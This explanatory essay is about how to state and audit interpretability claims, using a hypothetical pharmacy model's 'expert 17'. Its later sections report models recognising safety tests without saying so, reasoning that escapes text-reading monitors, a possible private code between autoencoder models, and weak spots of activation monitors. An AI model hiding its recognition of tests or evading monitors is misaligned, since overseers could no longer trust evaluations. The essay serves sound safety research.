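Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of two decompositions that could both be useful. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of a Qwen model. One processed each token separately, and the other processed the average activation over a whole conversation turn. They then gave both SAEs a conversation in which the assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The most active features in the first SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the most active feature in the second concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. The second looks more promising as an error monitor, but only a test on new conversations could show whether it works better.

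Validation is harder when nobody can label the behaviour by reading the conversation. A pharmacist can recognise a dangerous dose in a transcript, but a hidden intention may leave no trace in the text. Researchers often test their methods on models trained to misbehave, because they know the right answer in advance. A signal that works on those models may still miss misbehaviour that arose in another way, so anyone making a monitoring claim should state where the bad examples came from.

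### Ruling something out

"No other expert handles dosage questions", "the model can no longer give doses" and "the model has no tendency to deceive" are all absence claims. A single counterexample makes any of them false, and it may lie in a part of the model that nobody examined. By contrast, an unexamined pathway wouldn't change the measured effect of removing expert 17 or a monitor's measured hit rate.

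Removing experts one at a time can't exclude such a pathway, because several experts may be able to take over together. gpt-oss-20b has 768 experts across its 24 layers, which form 294,528 pairs and about 75 million groups of three. Testing every larger group is infeasible, and attention heads could also contribute. Searching a feature dictionary can't exclude such a pathway either. In the number-puzzle example, an analyst who looked only at the most active features of the first SAE could have concluded that the model contained no sign of the error.

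The company can test the behaviour instead. It can disable expert 17 and ask people to try to get doses out of the model by rewording questions, switching languages or fine-tuning it. If anyone succeeds, the claim is false. If 3,000 random dosage questions produce no doses, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of such questions would. But this test has a 97% chance of missing a pathway that only one question in 100,000 triggers. The company should therefore report how people searched and what they failed to find, without claiming that the behaviour is impossible.

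### Rewriting the claim about expert 17

The company originally told its auditor that "expert 17 handles medical dosage questions, so logging expert 17 logs them all." The first half is a location claim. The second half is an absence claim, though it resembles a monitoring claim, because the word "all" makes it false if even one dosage question bypasses the expert. Even if the first half were true, it wouldn't prove the second, because expert 17 could handle most dosage questions while some go elsewhere.

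The company could defend a narrower statement: "In version 3.2, we log every question that sends at least a quarter of its tokens to expert 17 in layer 12. The log included 470 of 500 new dosage questions and 8% of other questions. We will repeat this test before every update." This is a monitoring claim, and the auditor can check it without deciding what the expert "handles". The company promises to retest instead of making a persistence claim, which it couldn't yet support.

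If the company also wants to block dosage advice by disabling the expert, it needs an effect claim about doing so. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% would be a real effect, but the model would still answer most dosage questions correctly, so disabling the expert would be a poor safeguard.

### Matching claims to causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose a general way to limit claims to what the evidence supports, based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" of associations, interventions and counterfactuals. They illustrate the approach with a model that refuses harmful requests.

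If an analyst can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the evidence is on the first rung. It supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer could influence both the activations and the refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the evidence is on the second rung. It supports an effect under the tested conditions, but doesn't establish that this is the only refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). On the third rung, the analyst takes one prompt that got past the safeguards and asks which change would have made the model refuse it. The answer applies only to that prompt unless the analyst has a broader account of how refusal works.

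Monitoring claims need only evidence from the first rung, while effect claims need the second. For location and absence claims, an analyst can have evidence from the right rung and still be unable to rule out a second mechanism. Joshi and colleagues treat this "identification gap" as a separate problem, and it is the main problem for absence claims.

They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for some audit questions. An auditor can run the same prompt with and without expert 17, keeping any random choices fixed, and see both outcomes. Suppose removing the expert turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Average accuracy stays the same, but the paired runs show that the expert affected at least a fifth of the answers. A question like "Would the model have refused if it had been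 more honest?" remains difficult, because nobody knows exactly which change in the activations corresponds to more honesty.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often researchers' language exceeds their evidence. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method justified. They call these gaps "potential" because much depends on verbs such as "encodes", which some readers take as causal and others as a convention of the field. The result doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong, but an auditor who reads "encodes" in a company's report should ask what experiment it refers to.

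### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu want authors to state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. Authors would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions with the evidence for each, provide a way to challenge each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

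For a circuit found by activation patching, they list the two assumptions mentioned earlier, about complete pathways and dormant circuits, and add a third, that the metric must measure what matters. For the pharmacy company, these would be that no other expert does the same work, that disabling expert 17 doesn't activate a backup, and that the company's test questions measure the quality of dosage advice. An effect claim about accuracy on those questions can still hold if the first two assumptions fail, because the measured effect includes any backup. The claim "Expert 17 handles dosage questions" is much more vulnerable to those failures.

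Lin and Liu warn that "validation is not identification". None of the ten well-known papers they reviewed had a section dedicated to identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Five presented a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without distinguishing validation from identification, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the review shows that prominent work can omit its assumptions but not how common this is.

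A second review, of 30 papers, is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details. Abstracts rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the coders were almost certain to find no such section in any of the 30. They also agreed on how to classify the disclosure of assumptions only 57% of the time (kappa 0.26). Between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The disagreement may reflect unclear papers, as Lin and Liu argue, or an unclear coding scheme.

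### Making interpretability studies auditable

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later concluded that both were partly right and that they couldn't be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. An auditor who had read only one of the first two would have had no warning that its explanation was only partly right.

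Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing published work and post replications, failed attempts and partial results. Practices that prove useful would become guidelines, like those biologists agreed on for reporting microarray experiments. Auditors could also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. For example, the log's hit rate for expert 17 depends on the model version, the threshold and the test questions. If an update changed the router, the auditor could see at once that the hit rate needs retesting.

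Several of Lan and colleagues' example guidelines, such as repeating a method on random models and testing several types of prompt, address problems that the company could have. They also want the auditor to check any claim that a feature represents a concept by counting how many examples of the concept the feature misses, because absorption can create such gaps.

A minimality test checks that every component in a circuit is necessary for that circuit's performance. This removes unnecessary parts, but two different circuits can both pass, so guidelines meant to support absence claims would also need to include a deliberate search for a second circuit.

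Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they don't want auditors to trust the guidelines before they have been tested in practice. Auditors who share guidelines could also agree only because they all use the same settings.

### Cost, and whether disclosure changes anything

Stating assumptions takes a few paragraphs, while testing them can take far more work than the original study. The stability standard that Méloux and colleagues suggest would turn one circuit search into 100, and these would still cover only one method. Lin and Liu keep their proposal manageable by letting authors choose between a test, a sensitivity analysis and a statement of what result would count against the assumption, so an author could comply without running any new experiment.

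It is therefore unclear whether disclosure would change anyone's conclusions. Lin and Liu recognise that authors might fill the new section with standard phrases, and they want reviewers to reject these. Their historical cases support disclosure only indirectly. Researchers exposed the weakness of the patching experiment by running another experiment, and it also took an experiment to find that about a third of a large SAE's features were missing from a smaller one. A list of assumptions might have prompted those experiments sooner, but these cases don't show whether it would have. Such disclosure is routine in econometrics and has not ended disputes about identification there.

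Disclosure is most likely to matter when a decision depends on an untested assumption. Suppose the company writes, "We have not tested whether other experts can take over when expert 17 is disabled." The measured drop in accuracy still holds, but the auditor can no longer accept the claim that the model cannot give doses. The same sentence would change very little for a monitoring claim with good results on new data. Researchers could measure the benefit of disclosure by giving auditors the same evidence with and without stating the assumptions, then comparing their decisions.

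Companies can also take the easier option of dropping the claim about internals and reporting behavioural tests instead. This will often be sensible for dosage advice, but less so when the behaviour might not show up in the model's text.

### What laboratories and evaluators do now

This last concern is one reason for a recent change at Anthropic. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the company's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing networks completely into understandable parts, but now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

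The team's new priorities include monitors that read internal activations. Anthropic already uses some in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Relying on these monitors involves monitoring claims, which need good error rates more than a unique decomposition. The team also investigates why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. That is closer to a counterfactual question, and a natural test would be to change the suspected cause and rerun the same case. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the new priorities and doesn't present them as a response to non-identifiability.

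Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year earlier, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda praised Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its safety tests as tests. Anthropic's researchers changed the model's activations along a chosen direction, which is called steering, and observed how it behaved. Such an experiment can support an effect claim even if other parts of the model also help it recognise tests.

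*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two models could develop a private code in which "angry" means "this is a test", and the reconstruction would be just as good. Both start as copies of the model under study, which probably makes them more likely to use words with their ordinary meanings.

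Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. Such checks are needed because a plausible description is only a hypothesis about what the activation represents. The findings show that the tool can reveal things the model doesn't mention, but a search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence that there was nothing to find.

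One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an absence claim, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. The claim concerns the tendencies of whole models, so it doesn't require anyone to locate misalignment in a particular component. But as with other absence claims, the tests may have missed something. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

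METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agrees that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was relatively light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The disagreement is about how much the evidence can rule out, and it does not depend on whether a module assignment is unique.

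A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had raised a related concern. Its main objection was that misaligned reasoning could occur without being obvious in the evaluations. Monitors that read activations might eventually reduce this concern, but only if their developers can show how often the monitors miss such reasoning.

Auditors can apply these standards only if companies make claims precise enough to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies generally don't, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. The pharmacy company is in a better position because its auditor can count dosage questions, but it still has to replace "handles" and "all"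 with a stated test and a number.
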